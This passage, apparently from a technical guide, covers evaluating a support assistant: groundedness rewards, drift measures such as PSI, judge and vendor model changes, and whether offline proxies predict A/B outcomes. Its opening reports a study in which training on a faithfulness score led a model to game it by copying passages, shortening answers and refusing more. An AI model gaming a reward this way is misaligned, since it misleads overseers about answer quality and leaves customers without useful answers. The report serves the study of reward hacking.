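| Same, with a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 words | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |

Training on the reward alone made the score almost perfect but the answers much worse. The model copied most of its words from the passages, wrote a fifth as much, and gave far fewer of the expected answers.

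Copying pays because a copied sentence is almost always supported. Let ρ be the share of an answer's sentences that the model copied, s_c the share of copied sentences that have support, and s_a the same share for the sentences it wrote itself. The reward R is:

$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

In another dataset, human annotators found that 12.2% of the sentences models wrote themselves lacked support, compared with 1.9% of the sentences they copied. At those rates, a model that raises its share of copied sentences from 40% to 80% increases its reward from 0.919 to 0.960, even though the sentences it writes itself are no more reliable.

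The researchers tried two common defences, but each discouraged one way of raising the score and the model shifted to others. The first, a KL penalty, penalizes the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. It kept copying at the original level, but the model refused more than twice as often and wrote shorter answers with more empty sentences. The second subtracts points for copied words. Copying fell sharply, but the model declined to answer almost two-thirds of the questions, and its exact match was even lower than with no defence.

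GRPO made this worse because it gives every sentence in an answer the same credit. When an answer scores well overall, training makes its copied and empty sentences more likely along with its good ones. Among the sentences whose likelihood changed, GRPO made 72.0% of the copied ones more likely, compared with 75.5% of those that the model wrote itself and that the passages supported.

Pham and colleagues therefore credit a sentence only if the model wrote it itself, the passages support it, and the question alone doesn't support it. They also compare each sentence with all the others written for the same question, so a copied sentence gains nothing from being part of a good answer.

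On average across five question sets, Qwen3.5-9B's answers grew from 97 to 109 words after training, the share of copied words fell from 28% to 22%, and refusals nearly disappeared. The share of the model's own sentences that lacked support fell from 4.7% to 2.9%. Across four models and the same question sets, the median reduction in this error rate was 38%. In 75 comparisons, human annotators preferred the trained model's answers 22 times and the untrained model's 12 times, with the rest tied.

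But the answers were no more correct. Qwen3.5-9B's exact match on ASQA was 44.9 after training, about the same as before. The trained model also answered some questions that the passages didn't cover, and a judge preferred the untrained model's refusals to those answers. For the support company, that could mean the model answers questions it should hand off to a human.

On the original faithfulness score, the new method averaged 90.6 across all models and question sets, compared with 92.7 for training with the KL penalty. Two judges who compared whole answers preferred the new method's answers about 56% of the time, counting ties as half. A release criterion based on the higher faithfulness score would therefore have selected the version whose answers the judges preferred less often.

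### Why a proxy weakens under pressure

A groundedness score may track correctness across the answers a model ordinarily gives. But training a model on that score reinforces whatever raises it, including habits that were rare before and are unrelated to correctness. Researchers call this reward hacking, and the general tendency of measures to become less reliable when they are used as targets is often called Goodhart's law.

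A team can run into a milder form of this problem without training anything. Suppose it tries 20 versions of the assistant's instructions and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score reflects the version's real quality plus an unrelated error, such as the judge's bias toward a certain style. If quality and error are normally distributed and each varies by about one point between versions, the winner will typically score 2.6 points above average, but its quality will be only about 1.3 points above average. A less accurate score increases the apparent lead and reduces the real one. If the error varies by three points, the winner will typically score 5.9 points above average, but its quality will be only 0.6 points above average.

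Scoring the winner again with a different judge helps if the two judges make different mistakes. It doesn't help against copying, because the two other checkers that Pham and colleagues tried also rated copied sentences as better supported in almost every case. The support company can watch for this by recording answer length, the share of copied text and the refusal rate for each version. It also needs people to check a sample of each version's answers against the current policy, because those figures wouldn't show that an answer had accurately quoted a 30-day return period from an outdated page.

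## Measuring drift and telling harmful from harmless change

A team's figures for calibration error and groundedness can go out of date after release. Most drift measures are an easy way to watch for this because they need only logs of customers' questions and the assistant's replies, not labels, which are people's judgments of whether each answer was correct. But without labels, a team can't directly observe whether the answers have got worse.

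### What can change

At the support desk, the inputs change when the company launches a smart speaker and a fifth of customers start asking about it. The outputs change when the assistant starts writing longer replies or handing over more cases, because either the questions or something in the system has changed. The correct answer changes when the company cuts its return period from 30 days to 14. Researchers often call a change in the inputs covariate shift and a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers concept drift.

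Systems built on language models can drift in two more ways. The vendor may update the model without announcing it, which changes the outputs even though the company has changed nothing. The judge may also change, which shifts the scores even though the assistant and its customers are the same.

### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) compares how cases are spread over a set of groups at two points in time. Banks use it to check whether current borrowers resemble the ones on whom they built a credit model. If q_j is the share of cases in group j at release and p_j is the share now, then:

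$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_{j} (p_j - q_j)\,\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

A group adds nothing if its share is unchanged and a positive amount if the share rises or falls. Suppose the three-band assistant starts to get harder questions:

| Confidence | Share at release | Share now | Contribution to PSI | Accuracy, then and now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50% | 40% | 0.022 | 88% |
| 0.75 | 30% | 30% | 0 | 70% |
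| 0.45 | 20% | 30% | 0.041 | 50% |

The PSI is 0.063, below the usual alarm level of 0.1. Yet overall accuracy has fallen from 75% to 71.2%, because more questions are in the band where the assistant is right only half the time. If only the top band goes straight to customers, those answers are still right 88% of the time. The change mainly affects staffing, because people now handle 600 of every 1,000 cases instead of 500.

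The PSI can also be high when nothing is wrong. If parcel questions rise from 20% to 50% of cases in December, the PSI over the two topics is 0.42. If the assistant gets 90% of parcel questions right and 70% of the others, its overall accuracy rises from 74% to 80%.

The most dangerous case is the new return period. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 customers ask about it, and the assistant used to answer 95 of them correctly with confidence 0.95. After the change, it gives the same answers to the same questions with the same confidence, so the PSI is zero, but those 95 answers are now wrong. Overall accuracy falls from 75% to 65.5%, and accuracy in the top band, where no human checks the answers, falls from 88% to 69%. The company can catch this without a drift measure by retesting the affected questions whenever a policy changes.

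### Where 0.1 and 0.25 come from

By convention, a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 needs no action, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and a value above 0.25 may mean the model needs rebuilding. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these thresholds to an example in a 1994 work by Lewis, who coined the index's name. Lewis didn't tie them to any particular size of shift or allow for sampling error. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) also notes that people use them without considering how often they give false alarms or miss real shifts.

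Fixed PSI thresholds work badly because chance alone produces a higher PSI in a small sample. Potgieter and colleagues simulated borrowers in ten equal groups. With 50 borrowers and no real shift, the measured PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of samples. When they introduced a shift with a true PSI of 0.1, the measured PSI reached 0.25 in 55% of samples of 50, but in only 0.03% of samples of 500.

When nothing has changed, the PSI multiplied by the number of cases approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are groups. If the shares at release are known exactly, the three-band assistant's PSI over 1,000 cases would exceed 0.006 by chance only 5% of the time. The value of 0.063 therefore reflects a real change. With 50 cases, the PSI would exceed 0.1 by chance about 8% of the time.

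Potgieter and colleagues propose first choosing the largest tolerable shift, such as five percentage points in any group, and then deriving the alarm level from that shift and the sample size. This makes the alarm a more reliable test of whether the customers have changed. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) explicitly states that whether the predictions have got worse is outside the scope of such measures.

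### Drift alarms compared with measured performance

Hospitals provide the best evidence on how drift relates to performance, because they often learn later what happened to each patient. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts which emergency patients will be admitted. They built it on 133,814 visits to a hospital in Western Australia in 2016 and 2017, then tested it on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023.

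The PSI for patients' main complaint was above the alarm threshold of 0.25 in all but one quarter. The model's AUROC rose slightly, from 0.860 to an average of 0.875, so a team that watched only AUROC would have dismissed the alarms. But the ECE rose from 0.012 to 0.047, and the error in the predicted number of beds rose from almost zero to 7.4 a day. Part of the rise in error was to be expected, because the earlier figures come from the period on which the researchers built the model. Retraining the model every three or six months cut the bed error to between 4.0 and 4.5 a day. The alarms correctly signalled a problem, but they went off in almost every quarter, so they couldn't identify the worst one, which was early 2022.

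*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested drift alarms on 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Ontario. An alarm that used both the images and the classifier's outputs detected the arrival of COVID-19, with a delay, while the classifier's AUROC barely changed. The stable AUROC doesn't show that the shift was harmless, because the classifier looked for 14 findings defined before the pandemic and its AUROC couldn't reveal a failure to recognise the new disease. The alarm also needed many images. When the researchers replaced 40% of a sample with X-rays of men, it detected the change with 4,000 images but not with 500.

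A drift alarm can also coincide with a loss of performance that has another cause. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) used 27.8 million observations to examine a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to flag patients at high risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days. Among the tenth of patients with the highest scores, the share who were hospitalised or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3% between the first and last years of the study. Nineteen of the model's inputs had shifted, mostly during the pandemic, but a version retrained without those inputs lost just as much performance.

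A likely explanation is that hospitalisation and death became rarer among all patients, falling from 3.8% to 3.0%. The model flagged about 48% of the affected patients in both years. If it always flags a tenth of all patients and finds the same share of fewer cases, more of its flags must be false, which accounts for almost the whole decline.

Whether a change is harmful also depends on the model. In *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning*, two diagnostic models performed better and a third performed worse after an update to breast imaging software. An alarm based only on the images would have given the same result for all three models.

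Acting on drift alarms can still help. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* covers 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Retraining a model whenever a label-free monitor detected drift improved the model's performance during the pandemic. Retraining on a fixed schedule also helped in Western Australia, so some of the benefit in Toronto may have come from the retraining itself rather than when it was done.

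### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods estimate the loss of accuracy instead of the size of the shift. A simple one, which *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) calls difference of confidences, assumes that accuracy falls by as much as average confidence does. When the three-band assistant gets harder questions, its average confidence falls from 0.79 to 0.74. Subtracting the same five points from its old accuracy of 75% gives an estimate of 70%, close to the true 71.2%. The paper found that common measures of the distance between datasets did not reliably predict changes in accuracy under natural shifts, and that changes in confidence predicted them better.

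The method works only if the gap between confidence and accuracy stays the same. When the return period changes, average confidence doesn't change, so the estimate remains 75% while true accuracy is 65.5%. Any other estimate based on the logs would also miss the change, because the logs look identical whether or not the policy has changed. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that no method of estimating accuracy without labels works in general without assumptions about the model or the shift.

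Other methods give no estimate of accuracy but are meant to raise an alarm only when a shift is harmful. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method, D3M. The team trains a model from which it can draw many slightly different versions. For each batch of new cases, it finds the version that disagrees most often with the main model, and raises an alarm if that rate of disagreement is higher than the rates found in the same way for nearly all batches of old data. The versions tend to agree on familiar cases and disagree on cases for which the training data give little guidance, so a new mix of familiar cases should cause no alarm.

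In tests on hospital records, a model trained on data from before 2018 lost little or no performance in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. It did raise alarms when a model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 performed much worse on older patients. It was less dependable with small batches. With 50 heart patients at a time, it detected a harmful shift in 69% of tests on average, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs. D3M also works only if the correct answers to familiar questions stay the same, so it would miss the new return period. And it requires retraining the model's last layer, which a company that rents its model from a vendor usually can't do.

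*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tests a drift detector for models that make predictions from tables of data. The detector adds a check based on the model's confidence to an existing drift test, and raises an alarm only if both indicate a problem. On one set of harmless shifts, the share of tests without a false alarm rose from 42% to 97%, while average detection of harmful shifts fell only from 80% to 77%. But on bank marketing data, the model's confidence fell sharply under a harmless shift, and the detector avoided a false alarm in only 23% of tests.

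A few human labels remove the need for such assumptions. Suppose a judge marks 20% of this week's answers as wrong. People then check a random 100 of those answers and find 22 wrong, but the judge had marked only 18 of the 100 as wrong. The judge's rate is four points too low on that sample, so the corrected estimate for the week is 24%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to build an alarm whose false-alarm rate stays below a chosen limit, however inaccurate the judge is.

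They tested it on a small language model that answered questions, with one true label and 15 model-made labels at each step. After they introduced harder questions, the error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 when they used only the true labels. With GPT-4.1 as the labelling model, it came at about step 450. The model-made labels therefore saved some true labelling, but the delay was still long, at about 170 steps even with GPT-4.1.

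### When the model or the judge changes

Vendors' updates are common enough to plan for. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, checked 189 online model services hourly for over four months and found 37 likely changes. They sent each service the letter "x", recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, and tested whether their averages had changed. At GPT-4.1's prices, this costs about $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for repeatedly running a set of 100 algebra questions.

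The test is so sensitive that it can detect a single step of further training or a change of hardware, and many such changes may not matter to customers. It also needs token probabilities, which only 23% of the services available through the OpenRouter gateway returned. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes an alternative that needs only the output text. It searches for inputs on which even a tiny change to the model greatly alters the replies, then monitors the replies to those inputs.

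Choosing a dated version of a model reduces the risk of a silent change but doesn't rule it out. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reviewed nine providers. Five documented a way to stay on a particular version, and two published a central list of the version each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while it replaced the model behind it. No provider published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model it serves is the one it evaluated. The support company can check for changes by running the same stored questions, with the same passages, every week. Changes in what customers ask don't affect this test, so a lasting change in the answers must come from the system.

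The judge needs a similar check, on a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three judges score machine learning research proposals. The new Qwen judge was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than the old one. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific rationale for each. Zhang and Yang suggest collecting about 200 test scores before adopting a new judge. If only the average has moved, the team can adjust the scale. If the judge now ranks answers differently, the team has to rescore the old answers. If nearly all the scores are the same, the team shouldn't use the judge.

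A common way to monitor drift is to test the gap between the judge's grades and human grades at the 5% level each time a new score arrives. In *Who Drifted* (2026), Li found that this raised false alarms in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed, because each test is another chance to be wrong. Li instead places a running bet that the gap has changed, starting with a stake of 1 and updating it with each score. If the gap hasn't changed, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the team checks.

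A second bet tracks the quality of new answers. If both bets raise an alarm at about the same time, Li's rule attributes the alarms to a change in the judge, since a changed judge makes the other alarm unreliable. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method identified a judge change in all 60 runs. It did so in 110 of 120 runs after a switch to stricter scoring instructions, which also disturbed the scores for new answers. The rule can't detect when both the judge and the product have changed, so the team has to check the product again after repairing the judge.

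### What an alarm justifies

A drift alarm is a good reason to collect new labels, but the sample has to reflect current customers. If the team kept labelling cases in the old proportions of 50/30/20, it would still measure 75% accuracy when the true figure was 71.2%. The graders also need the current policy, or they will approve answers that give the old return period. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 75% to 71.2%, the team needs about 2,100 labelled cases from each period. For the same chance of detecting the fall to 65.5%, it needs about 360 from each.

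A team can justify pausing a rollout before the labels arrive, because a pause is easy to reverse. Pausing makes sense if the vendor's model or the judge has changed partway through a stage, since results from before and after the change are not comparable, or if mistakes on the unfamiliar cases would have serious consequences. An expected seasonal change, such as a rise in parcel questions in December, does not justify a pause.

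Rolling back needs stronger evidence that shows the old version would do better on today's cases. The team can test this by running both versions on the same newly labelled questions. If the return period has changed, the old version will quote the same outdated page, so the team needs to correct the page. If customers have started asking about a new product, the old version may answer those questions no better than the new one. If the vendor has changed the model, rolling back may solve the problem, but only if the vendor still offers the earlier model.

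## Testing whether a proxy predicts the outcome

A company can measure calibration error, groundedness and drift correctly without learning whether improving any of them helps its customers. Doctors faced a similar problem in the 1980s. They knew that people who had many irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so they prescribed drugs that suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this practice. It enrolled patients whose irregular beats had responded to a drug and randomly gave them either that drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

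Doctors used irregular heartbeats as a surrogate endpoint, or proxy, for survival. They could count the beats accurately, and the count predicted who would die. Drugs lowered the count, but more of the patients who took them died. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a proxy that normally accompanies a better outcome but makes the outcome worse.

### Why correlation across cases is not enough

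In 1989, the biostatistician Ross Prentice set out conditions under which a surrogate can replace the outcome in a trial. The treatment must affect both the surrogate and the outcome, and the surrogate must predict the outcome. The most demanding condition is that, among patients with the same surrogate value, the outcome must not depend on whether they received the treatment. The drugs in CAST evidently also affected survival in some way that the count of irregular beats didn't reflect.

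For the support assistant, Prentice's last condition would mean that customers with equally grounded answers are equally likely to have their cases resolved, whichever version wrote the answers. A correlation between groundedness and resolved cases doesn't establish this. Suppose the old version handles 1,000 cases:

| Questions | Cases | Grounded answers | Cases resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 95% | 90% |
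| Hard | 200 | 70% | 50% |

Suppose also that groundedness makes no difference to whether a case gets resolved, among either the easy questions or the hard ones. The company still resolves 84% of the cases with grounded answers and only 66% of the others, because easy questions are both better documented and easier to resolve. A new version then quotes the documents more often, which raises groundedness to 95% on hard questions and from 90% to 95% overall. Based on the gap between 84% and 66%, the company would expect the resolution rate to rise by about 0.9 points, but it stays the same. If the long quotations also confuse some customers, so that only 45% of the hard cases get resolved, the overall rate falls from 82% to 81%, which would be a small surrogate paradox.

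A team can't check Prentice's last condition for an ordinary offline evaluation. Schultzberg points out that the evaluation scores answers to stored questions while the A/B test measures outcomes for live customers, so no single case has both measurements.

Schultzberg also proves that Prentice's conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for a proxy to guide release decisions. In one of his constructions, the change affects the outcome only through the proxy in every A/B test, but a higher proxy helps users in half the tests and harms them in the other half. The conditions hold in every test, yet the size of a proxy gain doesn't indicate whether users benefit. In another, the proxy gain equals the outcome gain in every test, but the conditions fail because the proxy is only a noisy measure of what happened to each user.

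### Treating each past change as a trial

Drug researchers with results from many trials can check whether the treatments that improved the surrogate most also improved survival most. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, applies this to product changes. For each past change, the team records how much the offline score moved and how much the outcome moved in the A/B test. The proxy has surrogacy if changes in it predict changes in the outcome.

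His example is a support assistant with 200 past changes on record. The offline score is the share of answers that a judge passes, and the outcome is the share of cases resolved. All the figures are in percentage points:

| | Offline score | Cases resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Average true effect of a change | +0.5 | +0.05 |
| Standard deviation of the true effects | 2 | 0.3 |
| Standard error of each measurement | 1 | 0.3 |

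The true effects have a squared correlation of 0.6, so differences in the offline effect account for 60% of the variance in the outcome effect. The team doesn't see the true effects, however. It sees measurements with random error, which makes both sets of numbers more spread out and the relationship weaker. The offline effects have a true variance of 4, and the error adds 1. The outcome effects have a true variance of 0.09, and the error adds another 0.09. The team would therefore observe:

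$$R^2_{\mathrm{observed}} = \frac{4}{4+1}\times\frac{0.09}{0.09+0.09}\times 0.6 = 0.8\times 0.5\times 0.6 = 0.24$$

A team that found a squared correlation of 0.24 might reasonably give up on a proxy that is fairly good. Schultzberg corrects for this by subtracting the error variances, which the team can estimate from the size of each test. Random error doesn't change the covariance of the two effects, here 0.465, if the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. The subtraction therefore raises the squared correlation from 0.465² / (5 × 0.18), or 0.24, to 0.465² / (4 × 0.09), or 0.6.

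The correction works well on average, but the estimate for a single company can still be inaccurate. In a simulation using sets of 200 past changes, where the true value was 0.5 and there was as much error as real variation, the uncorrected estimates averaged about 0.13 and the corrected ones about 0.53. But a corrected estimate from a single set was typically off by about 0.17.

The errors in the proxy and the outcome may also be correlated. If the team scores the same live conversations that it uses to measure the outcome, an unusually easy group of customers will raise both numbers. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the corrected estimate averages 0.98 when the true value is 0.6, and the team will trust the proxy far too much. The correction also doesn't remove the bias from a judge whose errors differ between versions.

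### The release formula

Suppose the offline score of a new change rises by x points. Schultzberg assumes that the true effects of past and future changes follow a joint normal distribution. Let μ_S and μ_Y be the average true effects on the offline score and the outcome, V_S and V_Y their variances, and C their covariance. The standard error of the new offline measurement is e. The expected effect on the outcome is:

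$$m(x) = \mu_Y + \frac{C}{V_S+e^2}\,(x-\mu_S)$$

Some uncertainty about the outcome remains, with variance:

$$v = V_Y - \frac{C^2}{V_S+e^2}$$

The probability that the change fails to improve the outcome is Φ(−m(x)/√v), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the example, m(x) rises by 0.093 points for each point of offline score, and √v is 0.216. A change that gains one point offline has an expected effect of +0.096 points and a 33% probability of failing to improve the outcome.

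To keep that risk at or below a limit α, the team releases a change without an A/B test only if its offline gain is at least:

$$x^* = \mu_S + \left(z\sqrt{v}-\mu_Y\right)\frac{V_S+e^2}{C}$$

Here z is the normal value for the limit, which is 1.28 for a 10% limit. The result is 2.94 points. By the same reasoning, the team can drop a change that loses at least 3.02 points, because the probability that it would have helped is at most 10%. The team runs an A/B test on any change that falls between these two thresholds.

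About 14% of changes qualify for release and 6% for rejection, so about 80% still need an A/B test. The released changes improve the outcome by 0.38 points on average, compared with 0.05 for all changes. About 5% of them are false releases, meaning they don't improve the outcome. This rate is below the 10% limit because many released changes are well above the threshold.

A better proxy would settle more cases, but many changes would still need a test. With the same 10% limit, Schultzberg's figures are:

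| True squared correlation | Release above | Released | Dropped | Sent to an A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

Scoring more answers offline also lowers the threshold, but with diminishing returns. Halving the standard error of the offline score takes four times as many answers and lowers the threshold from 2.94 to 2.36 points. Doubling the standard error raises it to 5.18 points.

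### What can go wrong with the record of past changes

The formula treats the averages, variances and covariance as known, but a company has to estimate them from its own past tests. Schultzberg simulated this with a 5% risk limit and a true squared correlation of 0.6. With 100 past changes, the average false-release rate was 3.3%, but 20% of the simulated records produced a rule with a rate above 5%. That share fell to 13% with 200 past changes and 6% with 400, and the worst record led to a false-release rate of 16.8%. A company has only one record and can't tell whether it produces a rule that exceeds the limit. If it runs two A/B tests a month, it needs more than four years to collect 100, and by then the early tests will be of models that nobody uses any more.

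Combining all kinds of changes gives a longer record, but it can make effects on the offline score and the outcome look related when they aren't. Suppose small wording edits tend to lower both the offline score and the outcome slightly, while model swaps tend to raise both. The two effects will be correlated across all changes even if they are unrelated within each kind. Schultzberg constructs a case in which the squared correlation is zero within each of two groups and 0.81 in the combined data.

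In one of his simulations, the squared correlation was 0.72 for one kind of change and 0.02 for another. The combined figure was 0.27, which describes neither kind. When he applied the combined rule to the second kind, 10.6% of the releases were false, against a limit of 5%. A rule fitted to that kind alone would have required a gain of 13.5 points, and every change would have gone to an A/B test. The company therefore has to define its kinds of change before it looks at the results and keep a separate record for each.

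If the proxy has a weaker link to the outcome for a fifth of the changes and nobody can identify them, the rule can produce 26% false releases with a 10% limit. The link may also differ between users. *PROXIMA* (2026) proposes scoring a proxy's overall reliability and searching for groups of users for whom it fails. A new model may also change what people ask, which *When Both Sides Adapt* examines. Past A/B tests include this effect only for the changes that caused it, so a record of wording edits may not cover a new model that attracts different questions.

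Many records also leave out the changes that looked bad offline, because teams never ran A/B tests on them. This can make the corrected estimate overstate how well the proxy predicts the outcome, even though a narrow range of scores usually hides a relationship. The remaining offline scores may vary so little that subtracting the measurement error removes more variance than is left. In Schultzberg's example, the estimate is 1 when the true value is 0.6. His correction requires knowing the rule teams used to decide which changes to test.

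A proxy that has predicted the outcome well in the past may stop doing so. Once a company releases changes without A/B tests, it needs audits to check whether the relationship still holds.

### A test on headlines

Schultzberg tried the method on real data from the Upworthy Research Archive. The archive collects experiments in which a news site showed different readers different headlines for the same article. He removed unreliable tests and kept one comparison from each of the rest, which left 183 changes. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

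Both measurements were fairly precise, so error would have reduced the squared correlation only to about 68% of its true value, and even after correction it was 0.023. Under the formula, a headline needed a gain of 134 points to qualify for release, but the largest possible gain was 100, so all 183 changes would have gone to an A/B test. Schultzberg also split the changes into ten kinds, with only 9 to 27 changes in each. The squared correlation was at most 0.15 within any kind, and none showed a clear relationship.

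This is a useful check that the rule doesn't release anything when the proxy is poor. It is not strong evidence against offline evaluation, because clarity is an odd predictor of clicks. The judge was instructed to favour headlines that didn't hold back the point to force a click, but holding it back can be what makes people click. A support company could make a similar mistake by scoring how politely its assistant writes when customers mainly want their refund.

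### The favourable evidence from Nubank

The bank Nubank has published more encouraging results. Gupta and colleagues compared 11 versions (V0 to V10) of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries. For each version, they plotted the change in average offline failure rate against the change in customer satisfaction, both relative to V0. They measured satisfaction as the percentage of customers who would recommend the service after a support conversation, minus the percentage who would advise against it.

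Versions with lower failure rates had higher satisfaction. V8 and V10 cut the failure rate by about 20 to 25 percentage points and had the largest gains in satisfaction, about 37 points. V6 barely improved offline and barely changed satisfaction. The share of cases resolved without a human rose by 29 points, so the gains didn't come from handing difficult customers to humans.

Gupta and colleagues call the correlation strong, but ten comparisons with V0 are too few to establish how strong. Even if the correlation were 0.8, its 95% interval would run from about 0.34 to 0.95. The versions also built on one another. V0 could only search a knowledge base and transfer customers, and later versions progressively gained a set procedure, access to delivery data and the ability to send a new card. As an agent improves, the offline score and the outcome will both tend to rise, even if the score can't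 distinguish one small edit from another. Comparing each version with the one before it would be a harder test.

The team also used the offline scores to reject unpromising versions before any customer saw them. The results therefore don't show how many rejected versions customers would have liked, and a company needs to know this before it rejects changes on an offline score alone.

The offline measures were also much more specific than a general groundedness score. The five evaluators checked, for example, whether the agent had mishandled the reissue of a card, looked up the delivery data or written too much. The team used these checks to find failures, then changed the agent to fix them. This success supports measuring known causes of customers' problems, but it does not show that a higher share of supported claims would raise satisfaction.

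The evaluators made many mistakes, which supports the earlier point that an inaccurate score can still be useful. The check on delivery data agreed with the bank's analysts on only 73% of test cases, while always giving the more common answer would have agreed on 57%.

Results from Nubank's other agents suggest that the relationship between offline scores and customer satisfaction differs between topics. For an agent that helps customers with overdue debts, the failure rate measured by evaluators fell by only 3.5 points, while satisfaction rose by 40. For one that answers questions about credit limits, the rates of two kinds of failure fell by 15 and 11 points, and satisfaction rose by 4.5. Offline scores and satisfaction improved together for all five agents the bank describes. But each agent had its own evaluators, and a formula fitted to one agent would have badly predicted the change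 in satisfaction for another.

### Simulated customers

*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank now tests agent versions on simulated customers. One language model plays a customer in a full conversation with the agent, and another supplies the data the agent looks up. The researchers compared four versions of the card-delivery agent that had already served real customers, using 250 simulated and 1,000 real conversations for each.

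The versions' average failure rates in the simulation and in production had a correlation of 0.74. The simulation identified the best and worst versions but swapped the two in the middle. With four versions, a random ranking would do at least this well one time in six. A simpler simulator, built by prompting a model directly, ranked the best version last, so a team can't assume that every simulation will predict the production ranking.

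The simulated customers also wrote too much. They wrote 50 words or fewer in 22% of conversations, compared with 89% for real customers. More importantly, the same evaluators scored both sets, so the correlation shows that the simulation partly reproduces their scores on real conversations. It does not show that either set of scores predicts satisfaction.

Two live A/B tests followed. The first tested a broader agent for managing cards. The team had developed five versions and chose one that made unnecessary transfers to humans in 16.0% of simulated conversations, compared with 22.4% for the first version. In the live test, satisfaction was 37 points higher than in the control group, and the share of cases resolved without a human was 4.9 points higher. However, the control group used the old card-delivery agent, not the first version of the new one. The test therefore shows that the new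 agent was better than the old one, but not that improvement in simulation predicted improvement with customers.

For the second test, the team tried 29 configurations of openly available models in over 16,000 simulated conversations. It picked a Qwen model that left 22.6% of conversations incomplete, compared with 37.6% for the current model. The simulations also showed that the Qwen model failed far more often at retrieving a card's status (35.2% against 2.4%), so the team rewrote the prompt to reduce those failures before going live. After launch, the share of cases resolved without a human rose by 8.8 points, and satisfaction didn't change significantly. But the team didn't deploy any rejected configuration for comparison, and two successes are too few to estimate how often a simulated gain fails to carry over to live use.

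*A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score proposed changes to a shopping recommendation system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, and compared the scores with A/B test results. The score for technical correctness had a correlation of 0.742 with the test results. A successful proposal scored higher than an unsuccessful one 88% of the time.

The squared correlation is about 0.55, close to the 0.6 in Schultzberg's example, and random error in the A/B tests may have lowered it. But the proposals came from three parts of the app and several stages of the recommendation process, so some of the correlation could reflect differences between kinds of change. The model also judged written plans rather than a finished system's output. A support company would need to repeat the comparison with its own changes.

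### Netflix's early results

Technology companies have longer experience with a different kind of proxy, measured during an A/B test to predict what the result would be if the test ran longer. The economists Athey, Chetty and colleagues introduced one widely used method, the surrogate index, in 2019. A team first fits a model that predicts the long-term outcome from several short-term measurements, then applies it to both groups in a new A/B test and compares their average predictions. The method is valid if the short-term measurements capture every way the change being tested affects the long-term outcome, and if their relationship with that outcome is the same in the new test.

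In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) checked the method on 1,098 new variants from 200 tests of recommendation algorithms at Netflix. They predicted each variant's 63-day result from the first 14 days of the same measure. The statistical conclusions from the predicted and actual results agreed about 95% of the time.

That figure overstates how well the early prediction works, because about 79% of the 63-day results were not statistically significant, and always predicting "no clear difference" would have been right that often. Of the variants that Netflix would have launched on the early prediction, 79% had a significant gain after 63 days. The early prediction found 65% of the variants with such a gain. None of the variants it favoured proved significantly harmful.

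Some of the agreement also arises because the 63-day average includes the first 14 days and both figures come from the same people. If one group happens to contain keener viewers, both results will be too high.

Even so, the shorter tests could be worthwhile. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need about 53% more tests to find as many improvements, but could run up to four times as many tests if each took two weeks instead of two months. The support company could try to predict seven-day repeat contacts from the first two days. It would still have to show the new version to customers, so this method shortens an A/B test but doesn't replace it.

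Netflix also compares whole decision rules. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) used 123 past tests to estimate the total gain in the main outcome under different launch rules. A new combination of short-term measures did better than the existing one, and Netflix had since computed it for 257 tests. The researchers chose the 123 tests because these resembled the future tests in which they wanted to use the measure.

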